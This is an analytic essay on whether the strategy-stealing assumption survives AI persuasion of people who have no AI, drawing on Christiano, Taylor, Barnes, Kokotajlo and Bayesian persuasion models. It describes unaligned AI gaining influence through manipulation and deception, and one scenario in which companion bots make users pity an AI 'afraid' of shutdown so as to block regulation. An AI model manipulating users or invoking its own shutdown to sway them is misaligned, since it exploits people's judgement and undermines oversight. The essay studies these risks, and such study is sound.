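# Persuasion by AI-equipped actors and the strategy-stealing assumption for people without AI

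## What the strategy-stealing assumption says and whom it leaves out

The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever one party can do to gain influence over the long-run future, another party of similar size can do something analogous and gain about as much. Researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) use it to think about a world in which some powerful AI systems work for people and others do not. If the assumption is true, a group can expect to keep roughly the share of the world's resources it starts with. The assumption is most plausible for activities like earning money and building factories. It is a good deal less plausible for persuasion, and least plausible where a company, campaign or state uses capable AI to persuade people who have no such AI working for them.

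### Christiano's statement

The name comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano supposed that for every strategy an unaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a counterpart strategy that wins them a similar amount of "flexible influence".

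Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money, land and computing hardware are all flexible in this sense. A rule that permanently dedicates a forest to one purpose also shapes the future, but it isn't flexible, because nobody can redirect it afterwards. Flexibility matters because people are unsure what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal can start building towards that goal at once, and humans who built the same things would end up with a world that suits the AI. If they instead gather resources that would serve many different goals, they can decide later how to use them without falling behind. In the discussion under his post, Christiano treated this as a minimum, saying that even an AI that understood nothing about its user's values should do no worse than look for a strategy that is useful for a wide variety of long-term goals.

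"Stealing" is a game theory term for adopting a strategy that the other player could have used, and it doesn't involve taking anything. Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano at length in the comments, suggested "strategy matching" as a less misleading name.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, split evenly among 99 groups. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, nothing relevant distinguishes the hundred parties, so each human group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, and humans together should expect to keep 99%.

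Those numbers are Christiano's, but they rest on a more general proof in Jessica Taylor's post *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of $n$ players picks an action, and the rules then divide one unit of power among them in non-negative shares. The shares can depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else. Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, for any whole number $k$ above 1, a coalition that has at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players and knows the other side's policy can secure an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

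The proof divides the coalition into $k-1$ blocks, each as large as the opposing side. This is possible because the opponents make up at most $1/k$ of the players. Any leftover players can act however they like. Each block draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the opponents use. The opponents and these blocks then form $k$ interchangeable groups, which by symmetry have equal expected shares. Since all the shares sum to 1, the opponents can expect at most $1/k$ and the coalition at least $1 - 1/k$. Setting $k = 100$ gives the case of the AI with 1%.

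Only majorities get this protection. Taylor also constructed a symmetric game in which any majority can take nearly everything. Each player names a number, and the players who named the most popular number split all the power. A coordinated majority picks its number at random, so outsiders can only guess it. Even for majorities, the guarantee rises in steps as the coalition grows. A commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds cannot get more than half. These limits don't hurt humans who start with 99%, but the theorem offers much less to a group that starts out small.

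Taylor also noted that a coalition has to know something about its opponents' strategies to copy them, and that the right way to gain resources depends on one's situation. A plan that enriches the owner of a port may be useless to the owner of a farm. An "action" in the theorem therefore has to stand for a general method of gaining resources from one's own situation, and Taylor left open how to infer such a method from another party's behaviour. Christiano answered that no one has to watch the unaligned AI. The humans' own AI can use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, and alignment is supposed to supply a procedure that works equally well.

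The assumption is most plausible for resource gathering. An investment plan works the same way whoever receives the profits, so an aligned AI can follow the same plan as an unaligned one. Control of resources is also one of the main ways anyone's preferences affect the future, so an assumption that holds for resources covers much of that influence. This is roughly why Christiano regards it as a good approximation.

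He does not regard it as strictly true, and his post lists eleven ways it could fail. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, sorted most of them into three groups:

- Some goals are easier to pursue than others. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals whose achievement is easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals.
- The real world is not a unit-sum game. A party that threatens to destroy things can use the threat in bargaining, and a small group benefits from public goods (such as a lower risk of extinction) while having less reason to pay for them.
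- People want things besides long-run influence. They want to stay alive, and to stay in touch with the rest of the world without losing their minds, and an AI competitor may have no such expenses.

Wei Dai read the list as a research agenda, with the "assumption" as something to try to make true. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. On either reading, the assumption can still hold approximately despite many small failures, so the importance of each failure depends on its size.

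### People without capable AI

In the argument, each of the 99 human groups has AI as good as its opponent's. Christiano makes this explicit in his account of copying, where an AI finds the matching strategy. The guarantee in Taylor's proof depends on the blocks being interchangeable. A company that can hold a million tailored conversations at once can take actions that an ordinary person without AI cannot, so the two are not interchangeable and the guarantee does not apply.

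Unassisted people are people with no capable AI working for them, and their situations differ. Some use no AI and judge what they hear with their own knowledge and any help they get from friends, newspapers and professionals.

Others have weak AI, such as a small free model against a persuader's much stronger paid one. How far they count as unassisted probably depends on the task. A modest model might be good at checking a quoted statistic but fail to detect that a month of friendly messages has been steering its user towards a purchase. Wei Dai's main objection to Christiano suggests that even excellent AI may not close the gap completely, because an assistant that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand a complicated strategy well enough to adopt it. Christiano replied that the user only has to want something like more resources and continued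 control over them, and can leave it to the AI to work out which resources are worth having.

People whose only AI is a chatbot that also serves a sponsor are the least obvious members of the group. Their model may be as capable as any on the market. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) worry that advertising could fund chatbots and the highest bidder could control their biases. Advertising has since reached chatbots. On questions where the sponsor has a stake, a more capable model could leave the user worse off, because the extra capability may serve the sponsor.

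People without AI can still compete for material resources if they have savings, because they can buy shares in companies that use AI. Persuasion is a harder problem for them because it is more difficult to have someone else judge every message they receive.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change beliefs, wants or actions by communication, whether or not it works through good reasons. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the words in much the same way. They treat persuasion as an umbrella term that also covers "rational persuasion", which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. (Some philosophers reserve the bare word "persuasion" for the rational kind,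 so it is worth checking which sense an author has in mind.)

A fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise to a client is a clear case of rational persuasion, because the coach's aim is open, the evidence is relevant, and the client can weigh it. The example that opens *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) is a clear case of manipulation. Journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". An advertiser who does this chooses the moment because the teenager's judgement is weak, and the teenager doesn't know that anyone chose it.

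A lot of real persuasion mixes the two. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and the same coach might cite the health evidence and shame the client's body in one conversation. Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define it similarly, as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives guilt trips and nagging as counterexamples to the idea that manipulation must be covert, since both are hard to miss and people commonly call them manipulative.

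El-Sayed and colleagues ask whether an AI's output exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade someone's decision-making. They do not require secrecy. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find no consensus definition of manipulation and describe four dimensions on which existing definitions vary: incentives (whether training rewards the system for changing people), intent (whether the system reliably acts on that incentive as part of something like a plan), covertness and harm. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but doubt that anyone can say in general how much a person has to be unaware of.

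Carroll and colleagues also describe a useful borderline case. Someone who does not want a friend to board a plane tells her about recent plane crashes, all of which really happened. If secrecy is the test, the answer depends on whether she knows what the speaker wants. Saying "I wish you'd stay, and look at these crashes" is open influence, while just forwarding the news stories is not. Both probably count as manipulation under the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, because a few vivid disasters make flying seem more dangerous than it is. But every statement is also true and relevant, which is what they ask of rational persuasion. If harm is part of the definition, the answer could also depend on how much she needed to make the trip.

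Selective truth-telling is especially relevant to AI because a persuader with enough facts to choose from may rarely need to lie. Jones and Bergen note that language models have absorbed a far wider range of facts than any individual has. They use selective truth-telling as their example of why there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

Whether a persuader uses truths or lies matters less for the strategy-stealing assumption than one might expect. A person who gives away savings or a vote because of carefully selected truths transfers as much influence as a person who does so because of a lie. The distinction does affect whether the transfer should be called a loss, since someone who learns something relevant and changes plans as a result is presumably using their influence better than before.

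### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard way to measure persuasion is to compare people who receive a persuasive message with a control group who do not, ideally with random assignment. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of this general kind at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read static information cards. Afterwards they rated the belief again and made some choices about real commitments, including one of money. The effect is the difference between the groups, so it depends on what the control group did. Here the cards were themselves one-sided, so the studies measure the effect of a conversation relative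 to slanted reading. The same conversations would probably show a larger effect against a control group that read nothing. The measure also does not separate manipulation from other persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

Most results are reported in percentage points. If the average final rating is 58 among people who talked to the AI and 52 in the control group, the effect is 6 points. Actions are measured by the share of people who act, so if 14% of one group sign a petition and 10% of the other do, the effect is 4 points. Some researchers convert this into a persuasion rate, which leaves out people who would have acted anyway. In the petition example, 90 in every 100 people would not have signed without the message and 4 of them did, a rate of about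 4.4% (assuming the message reached everyone in the first group). Others report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 6-point effect is 0.24 standard deviations. This lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but the same 6 points would be 0.5 standard deviations on a topic where people already mostly agreed and the standard deviation was 12. Points also mean different things for attitudes and actions. A 6-point rise in the share of people who act means that about six more people in every hundred acted, whereas a 6-point rise in an average rating may mean that nearly everyone's view shifted slightly, and perhaps that nobody will act differently.

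## How persuasion breaks the assumption

Suppose a household owns 1% of the world's resources and wants them eventually spent on restoring wetlands. It invests as well as anyone else, so it still owns 1% when its last member dies. But over years of conversation, an AI has persuaded the family to leave everything to a cause that the AI's operator favours. Judged only by the household's property, the strategy-stealing assumption held throughout, even though none of that property goes to restoring wetlands.

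The resources that would have gone to the wetlands now go to the operator's cause. If the cause started with 1% of all resources, it now has 2%, and the operator needed only conversations to bring this about. The operator doesn't have to succeed very often, either. If it persuades the owners of a twentieth of everyone else's resources to make the same bequest, its cause ends up with about 6%.

Three things might prevent the wetlands' supporters from doing the same in return. The household may be open to persuasion when its opponent isn't, it may be easier to persuade people of the operator's cause, or only the operator may have a capable AI. Christiano's list of eleven failures includes the first two, as "persuasion as fragility" and "asymmetric persuasion". The third, unequal capacity, extends the argument to people without capable AI. All three can apply at once, but they call for different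 remedies.

### Fragility: one side can change its mind

An aligned AI needs a description of its goal, and a natural one is "whatever this person wants". Christiano points out that an opponent then only needs to change what the person wants, because the AI will pursue the new goal. The opponent doesn't have to defeat the AI or hurt the person. The household in the example has no AI, but its lawyer and bank are in much the same position, because they carry out the family's most recent will.

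An AI with a fixed goal doesn't have this weakness. The wetlands' supporters could send it the best case for wetlands ever written, and its goal would stay the same. So fragility remains a problem even when both sides have equally good tools of persuasion. The problem is smaller when people run the persuading organisation, because they can change their minds too. But it is hard to argue a company out of selling its product or a campaign out of trying to elect its candidate.

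Wei Dai objected that a deferential AI will also defer to its user's mistakes, and unaligned AIs would be around to exploit them. In the comments under Christiano's post, Dai compared the user's situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human can see the opponent's position improving but can't stop it except by handing every move to another AI that simply plays to win.

Christiano's reply, that the AI can do the planning as long as the user wants to stay in control, is a reasonable answer to planning errors. It is weaker against persuasion, because a persuader can change whether the user wants to stay in control. Christiano nearly granted this in the same discussion, where he said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and that this failure probably belonged in his post. The household's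 bequest is nearly the same kind of failure.

Dai has also argued that it will be easier to train AI to manipulate people than to protect them. Someone training a manipulative AI can check whether the target has adopted the intended values or started acting in the trainer's favour, which gives a clear training signal. A protective AI would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. One reply is that people can reason explicitly and notice when an argument is leading to a strange conclusion. Dai accepts that this may stop a lot of exploitation by other humans but doubts that it would work against much stronger optimisation, and suggests that human persuaders may already have overcome this defence in cults.

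### Asymmetric persuasion: some causes are easier to sell

Even if everyone is equally open to persuasion and equally good at it, some values may spread more easily than others. Christiano gives the example that it might be easier to convince people of a simple ideology like "maximize the complexity of the universe" than of something more complicated and subtle. People with subtle values could then copy the same method of persuasion exactly and still persuade fewer people. He credits Dai with emphasising this failure and thinks it ultimately matters more than fragility, because it applies before anyone has powerful AI.

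A rough calculation suggests how much a small difference could matter over long periods. Let $s$ be the share of resources whose owners favour the easy cause. Suppose each cause wins over the other's supporters at a rate proportional to the resources behind it, with effectiveness $b$ for the easy cause and $a$ for the subtle one. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (b-a)\,s\,(1-s)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $s$ never changes, and the strategy-stealing assumption holds for persuasion as well as for property. If $b$ is larger, the easy cause keeps growing towards 100% from any starting point above zero. Growing from 1% to 50% takes about 92 years with a gap of 0.05 per year, and about 920 years with a gap of 0.005.

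These numbers are only illustrative, and the model's assumptions that the advantage never fades and that everyone stays persuadable are both doubtful. If only the owners of a fixed 10% of resources can ever be persuaded, the loss stops at 10%. Christiano similarly argues that people who care less about the long run than an AI does may give it a one-time advantage, but that this doesn't change the basic dynamics. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Still, a bounded loss is very different from a compounding one, so it matters a lot whether only a few people can be persuaded or nearly everyone can.

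Simplicity could make a cause easy to spread, and so could telling followers to convert others and to keep their children from leaving. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, focused on ideologies that do this in a 2021 account of persuasion risk. Such ideologies already tend to grow, but children drift away, converts pass on a garbled version, and false claims put some people off. Highly persuasive AI could remove many of these obstacles, so that an ideology's success would depend more on how aggressively it spreads itself and less on whether it is true. Barnes thought that in the extreme case this could end in stable authoritarianism or in isolated ideological groups with little ability to cooperate.

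In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) similarly expects ideologies with access to AI persuasion to become harder to dislodge and better at spreading. Because access will be uneven, he thinks the likely result is fewer and more powerful ideologies. He also expects believers to use the tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs. That would help protect them from persuasion by outsiders, but it would also make it harder for them to discover that they were wrong.

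Asymmetric persuasion is of limited use to an AI with strange goals, because a cause has to appeal to people before it can spread this way. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would have trouble finding converts unless it passed its goal off as something else, which takes deception as well as an easy message. On its own, asymmetric persuasion mostly shifts influence from subtle human values to catchier ones. Whether that is much better than losing influence to an AI with strange goals probably depends on the values.

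### Unequal capacity: only one side can produce the message

Now suppose that wetlands are just as appealing as the operator's cause. A few years of patient, well-informed conversation tailored to this family would have worked equally well for either cause. The operator's cause wins because nobody who favors the wetlands can supply that conversation.

Christiano's list doesn't quite cover people without AI, since he was thinking about humans who have it. The nearest entry is the first, where people can build smart AI but not aligned AI, so he concludes that they can't necessarily use AI to gain flexible influence. People without AI are in the same position even if aligned AI exists and works well, because other people control it.

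The objection that capacity is just another resource is partly right. A household as rich as the operator can buy the same AI, and the assumption doesn't imply an equal result for a poorer household, which isn't a party of similar size. But training a model and learning how people respond to it are expensive, while each further conversation is cheap, so a thousand households that each have a thousandth of the operator's budget can't each buy a thousandth of its persuasion. Their combined budget equals the operator's and they could match it together, but they would have to organise first, and most of them may not know that they have an opponent.

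Kokotajlo describes AI persuasion tools such as analysers that test how audiences react, feeders that choose what people see, chatbots that talk to the target, and coaches that advise a human persuader on what to say. Many persuasion strategies only work after a lot of refinement on a particular kind of target. No human persuader has enough conversations to do this, but a system that learns from millions of conversations might. The advantage would also tend to grow, because larger users have more money and data, and the tools improve with use.

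He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and the balance to shift somewhat in favour of persuaders. He doesn't expect any of this to drive the world insane, but he thinks modest shifts matter, and says that a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

Barnes put more weight on time spent with a person than on skill at arguing. Advertisements and posts reach a lot of people briefly. Friends and partners probably have much more effect on someone's views, and an AI companion can be a friend to a million people, which no human can. Barnes's benchmark for "moderately competent" persuasion is a companion tailored to one person, with even odds that after some months the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to keep talking. Without needing superhuman arguments, it would then affect their opinions about as much as a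 fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controlled it could choose which opinions it expressed.

According to the same account, however, people whom strangers could easily talk into acting against their own interests would have done badly over evolutionary history, so short conversations with untrusted parties shouldn't usually change what someone does in important ways. One brilliant message is therefore unlikely to give its sender control over what the household wants. This reasoning applies much less to an assistant that the family has trusted for ten years.

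### Culture and political influence

In real societies, property and persuasion affect each other, though the household example treats them as separate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose their influence over society gradually, without a sudden takeover, as AI systems replace them. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural changes in turn alter economic and political behaviour. They think these effects could reinforce one another until the loss was effectively irreversible.

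This matters for strategy-stealing because the material share may soon change after the persuasion. If an AI company convinces voters that it should pay less tax, it gets richer and can then spend more on persuading them. The household kept its 1% until the end only because nobody tried to change the rules that protected it.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that culture might stop serving people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their work, praises this argument in particular. Cultures have always had to keep people alive and productive, because a society that ruined its workers would fall behind. Once AI does the work, that constraint disappears. Governments may also change, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less incentive to look after them.

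However, the notes give reasons to doubt this conclusion. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money will still decide what to pay for. Those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. This seems like a decent answer to addictive apps, but it works less well for the household, which lives in comfort and looks successful to its neighbours. The harm falls on the wetlands after the last member dies, so nobody sees a bad example to avoid. The reply also offers little to people who have no savings and therefore little say over what culture gets made.

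*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds it far more convincing that power would concentrate in a few human hands than that all humans would lose it. That is little comfort to people without AI, who lose influence either way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The persuasion argument depends less on this assumption than the full scenario does, because Barnes and Kokotajlo both thought AI could become a powerful persuader well before it could do everything else.

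### Cutting off contact or forbidding the strategy

Christiano notes that people could defend themselves against persuasion by talking to others only in extremely controlled settings, but that they may be unwilling to accept such restrictions. He thinks this could make persuasion a worse problem than physical danger, because people are fairly happy to avoid a plague but much less happy to avoid each other. Avoiding only AI wouldn't be enough, since a friend may be repeating what an AI said. Dai also made this point, and added that total isolation would be very bad for a person's own moral development.

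A milder option is for the household to put its money into an irrevocable trust for wetlands today. This protects the money from all three failures, because nothing anyone says later can change where it goes. But the household also can't redirect the money if it later learns that the wetlands are beyond saving, or comes to care more about something else for good reasons. The assumption is about flexible influence, and the household would have kept its share by giving up that flexibility.

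Isolation also does more harm as more people choose it. Barnes expected that fear of hostile AI would give parents another reason to let their children see only material that matched the family's ideology. Each family might be protecting itself sensibly, but together they would lose much of their ability to reason about shared problems.

Forbidding the strategy looks more promising. Christiano observes that a large coalition can stop a minority from using a strategy instead of copying it. Taylor's symmetry argument requires both sides to have the same actions available, and a ban can achieve that by taking an action away from the stronger side. A ban is best suited to cases where the sides have unequal capacity. For example, if no AI may discuss a user's will on behalf of a possible beneficiary, the wetlands and the operator's cause again compete on similar terms, and the household doesn't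 need its own AI.

It is much harder to see how a ban could address causes that are easy to sell. People would still prefer simple ideas, and a law against appealing messages would prohibit a lot of ordinary speech. A ban on manipulation would help with fragility, but only if regulators could recognise manipulation, a task Dai thinks is very hard to automate.

The majority also has to want the ban, and persuaders can change what it wants. In one of Barnes's pessimistic scenarios, companies respond to the threat of regulation by having their companion bots make users feel sorry for an AI friend that "is afraid" of modification or shutdown. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes the slow pace of these changes as somewhat reassuring, because people can watch the problems emerge and respond with much better information than they have now. That is a fair point about harms people can see,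 but it might fail in the case that most worries Kokotajlo, where persuasion tools make society worse at noticing and solving problems in general.

### Allies with AI

The household might not need its own AI if someone with a good one shares its values. A conservation charity with such an AI could talk to people about wetlands as patiently as the operator talks to them about its cause. This would remove much of the inequality in capacity.

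It depends on how common the household's values are among those who have AI. Christiano makes a similar point about strategies that involve working with like-minded people, which a group can copy only if its values are as common as its opponent's. Plenty of people with capable models care about wetlands, but a family that wants to keep a small language alive, or to leave one particular farm as it is, may find none who share its goal.

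Some very common wishes don't have a sponsor either. Retailers with AIs compete over what the customer buys, but none of them has much reason to argue that the customer should keep the money. Millions of people may prefer to save and still have nobody with a comparable AI encouraging them to.

Allies also have their own interests. The charity wants the bequest for its own projects and might use the same tactics as the operator. The family would hear from two skilled persuaders instead of one, and its will would be just as easy to rewrite, so fragility remains. (Economists have formal models of when competition between persuaders leaves an audience better informed.) Asymmetric persuasion remains too, because an hour spent arguing for a subtle cause still achieves less than an hour spent arguing for a catchy one.

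A truthful assistant for each person would be better than an ally with a cause. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that giving everyone an AI that represents their interests could fix many of the political problems. It also describes how this could go wrong even if nobody forbids such assistants: people might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down unwelcome facts, and treat warnings from those with more truthful AI as attacks on their status. Companies will also have assistants, probably with far more computing power than a household can afford.

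### Changes of mind that people would endorse

In a different version of the story, the AI shows the family that their wetlands charity has been stealing donations, so they choose another cause. The property figures are identical, with nothing going to the original plan and 1% to the new cause, but few people would call that a loss.

Christiano endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation. He is also perhaps ten times less worried about values changing from one generation to the next than about other kinds of drift, partly because his own values came about that way. But he doesn't endorse everything that convinces people. If someone used a brute-force search to find an argument that persuaded people to maximise the complexity of the future, he would not conclude that their decision was probably fine.

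The good cases seem to differ from the bad ones in how the change came about. A better test than asking people afterwards is whether they would have agreed beforehand, knowing who would be talking to them, why and how. Most families would welcome an honest audit of their charity, but few would agree to a ten-year friendship meant to change their will. Asking afterwards doesn't help because the family would approve of its new will in either case.

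This test has problems. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* observes that ethical systems disagree about whether a given change in values is corruption or improvement, and that it gets harder to work out what anyone would have valued without AI as people and AI systems become more entangled. Commenters under Christiano's post noted that a person who has reflected for a long time will disagree with their present self about many things, so acting on the reflective view may leave the present person unhappy. Christiano thinks some idealised process of reflection is the best available guide to what people actually want, but allows that a particular process could fail.

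A person would also endorse more than one possible change. The family might be glad to learn how cheaply malaria nets save lives, and equally glad to learn how much flood damage wetlands prevent. Which it hears about, and how often, depends on who has the AI. Even if every conversation were honest and welcome, the persuader would still have a large influence on where the money went. The appeal to endorsement therefore reduces the loss from unequal capacity but doesn't remove it.

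### Which premises are empirical

Part of the argument follows from definitions. People can change their plans for their property without any change in what they own, so a measure of property alone will miss this kind of loss. The size of the loss depends on several claims that could turn out to be false:

1. Conversations with AI change consequential decisions as well as stated opinions, and the changes last until the decisions take effect.
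2. The changes favour some causes over others for a long time, either because those causes are easier to sell or because their supporters have better AI.
3. Enough people are persuadable that the losses continue, instead of stopping once a susceptible minority has changed its mind.
4. People would not have approved of the process if they had understood it in advance.

The first three are empirical. The fourth is partly empirical, since researchers can describe a method of persuasion to people and ask whether they would accept it, but how much weight to give their answers is an ethical question.

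Neither of the early accounts claimed much certainty. Barnes guessed that persuasion was about a tenth as large a threat as more standard AI alignment failures, though a quarter of those failures might involve society-wide persuasion. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion would be more important than alignment. Both wrote before capable chatbots were widely used, so they had to reason largely from advertising, propaganda and social media.

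## What economic models of persuasion predict

Most economic models of persuasion assume listeners who are very hard to fool. They know who is talking and what the speaker wants, and they draw the right conclusions from whatever they hear. A persuader can still gain influence over them, so the threat to the strategy-stealing assumption doesn't depend on ordinary people being gullible. But in these models there is a limit to how much influence the persuader can gain.

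### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether someone can benefit from choosing what evidence a fully rational person sees. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge only wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she could go either way, and the model assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

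Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is a less precise investigation that flags every guilty defendant and also flags each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60 and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

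| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 100 |

The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted because evidence cannot shift a rational person's beliefs on average. If a test sometimes raises the judge's estimate of guilt, it must lower it at other times, so that the average stays at 30%. Here the average is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. More generally, if the listener starts with belief $\mu$ and acts at a threshold $t$ above it, the persuader can get her to act in at most $\mu/t$ of cases. A judge who started by thinking that 5% of defendants were guilty would convict at most 10%.

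Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging rule is the only restriction on a rational listener's beliefs. They make the strong assumption that the persuader commits to an investigation and reports its results truthfully. But they also show that a persuader facing a rational listener does no better in other communication games, so the result is an upper bound. If the judge is rational, even an extremely skilled prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases.

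The judge is right 70 times in 100 whether the prosecutor investigates or nobody does. Free evidence can't leave a rational listener with fixed aims worse off on average than no evidence, because she can always ignore it. However, 60 verdicts in every 100 depend on who controls the evidence. A defence lawyer in charge of it would present none, and the judge would acquit everyone and still be right 70 times. A donor who wants to support whichever cause is probably best could be in much the same position.

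Using no evidence as the baseline can also understate the harm the prosecutor does. If a neutral investigator would otherwise have found the truth, the prosecutor reduces the judge's correct verdicts from 100 to 70. Whether a persuader harms a rational listener therefore depends on what the listener would have learned otherwise.

A seller can use the same method. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, the seller's best free trial convinces some customers that the product isn't for them and leaves the rest only just willing to buy. On average, these remaining customers do no better by buying than by choosing the alternative, so the seller captures the whole benefit of the trade.

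### How well the persuader knows the listener

To arrive at 3/7, the prosecutor must know exactly what the judge believes and how sure the judge needs to be to convict. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) argues that persuaders often lack such detailed knowledge of a listener's preferences. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a persuader who doesn't know the listener's starting belief and sees only past decisions. In the simplest setting, the persuader gets the best worst-case result by designing the evidence for the lowest starting belief that fits those decisions.

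This uncertainty helps the judge. Suppose her starting belief is really 30%, but her record is consistent with one as low as 20%. The cautious prosecutor flags only a quarter of innocent defendants. The judge convicts 47.5 people in 100 on average, and gets 82.5 verdicts right instead of 70. An AI that had learned from years of conversation how a person makes decisions could take away most of this benefit, even if everything it told them was true.

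### Competition between persuaders

The prosecutor's advantage disappears if the defence has the same freedom to investigate. When the chance of guilt is between 50% and certainty, the defence gains from more evidence, because some of it could bring the judge below her threshold for conviction. When the chance is between zero and 50%, the prosecutor gains from more evidence. One side therefore has a reason to keep investigating until the judge is certain, so she learns the truth and every verdict is correct.

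That depends on both sides being able to produce the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition between persuaders can leave the audience more or less informed than collusion would. It never leaves the audience less informed if, roughly, each persuader can alone bring about any outcome that is more informative, whatever the others reveal.

People without capable AI may fail this condition badly. Suppose the defence can recheck only six of the prosecutor's 60 flagged cases and honestly reports what it finds. On average, it clears three people. The judge then convicts 57 people instead of 60 and is right 73 times instead of 70, which is only slightly better than with no defence.

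Adding more persuaders doesn't necessarily help either. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each persuader reveals more as their number grows, and approaches full disclosure when there are very many. But these persuaders are all alike and each promotes its own proposal, so the result doesn't show that more persuaders help people who want something nobody is promoting, such as saving the money.

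In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985, published 1986), Milgrom and Roberts studied persuaders who can withhold facts but can't lie. A sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competing persuaders, because she can treat silence as bad news. If a used-car seller doesn't mention the mileage, she assumes it is high, so every seller except the one whose car has the highest mileage has a reason to disclose it.

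Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among persuaders isn't generally enough to protect a naive listener, who takes what she hears at face value, though it can be if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions for a courtroom. Both parties must be equally informed and have access to evidence that proves the truth, and one must prefer the decision a naive judge would reach if she knew everything.

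If only one party can find and present evidence, the conditions about knowledge and access both fail. Suppose ten facts bear on a case, five on each side, and only the prosecutor can afford to look for them. The naive judge hears five facts for conviction and none against. The defence would want to raise the other five but doesn't know what they are. A more sophisticated judge would suspect that something was missing, but unless she knew how much there was to find, she could only guess how far to discount the prosecutor's evidence.

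Institutions can reduce this inequality without making the two sides equally rich. Kusterer and Wambach (2019) modelled two opposed parties who pay to search for evidence, one of whom gains more from winning than the other. Limiting the number of dimensions they may investigate can make the search more balanced and increase the total amount of searching. A hearing limited to three agreed questions might therefore serve the weaker side better than one with no limit on what is relevant.

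Laboratory experiments give mixed support to the idea that competition between persuaders helps listeners. In Wu and Ye's experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (which shares its title with Gentzkow and Kamenica's article), single persuaders used noisy signals and listeners followed them, much as in the courtroom example. Two competing persuaders revealed more information in total. But when Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari let equally informed persuaders misreport at a cost, adding a second, opposing persuader did not improve listeners' decisions. One likely reason the results differ is that a rival's evidence helps listeners much less if the rival can make it up. If so, AI that makes convincing fabrications easy to produce would make competition less helpful to listeners, even when both sides have the AI.

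### Listeners who are not ideal reasoners

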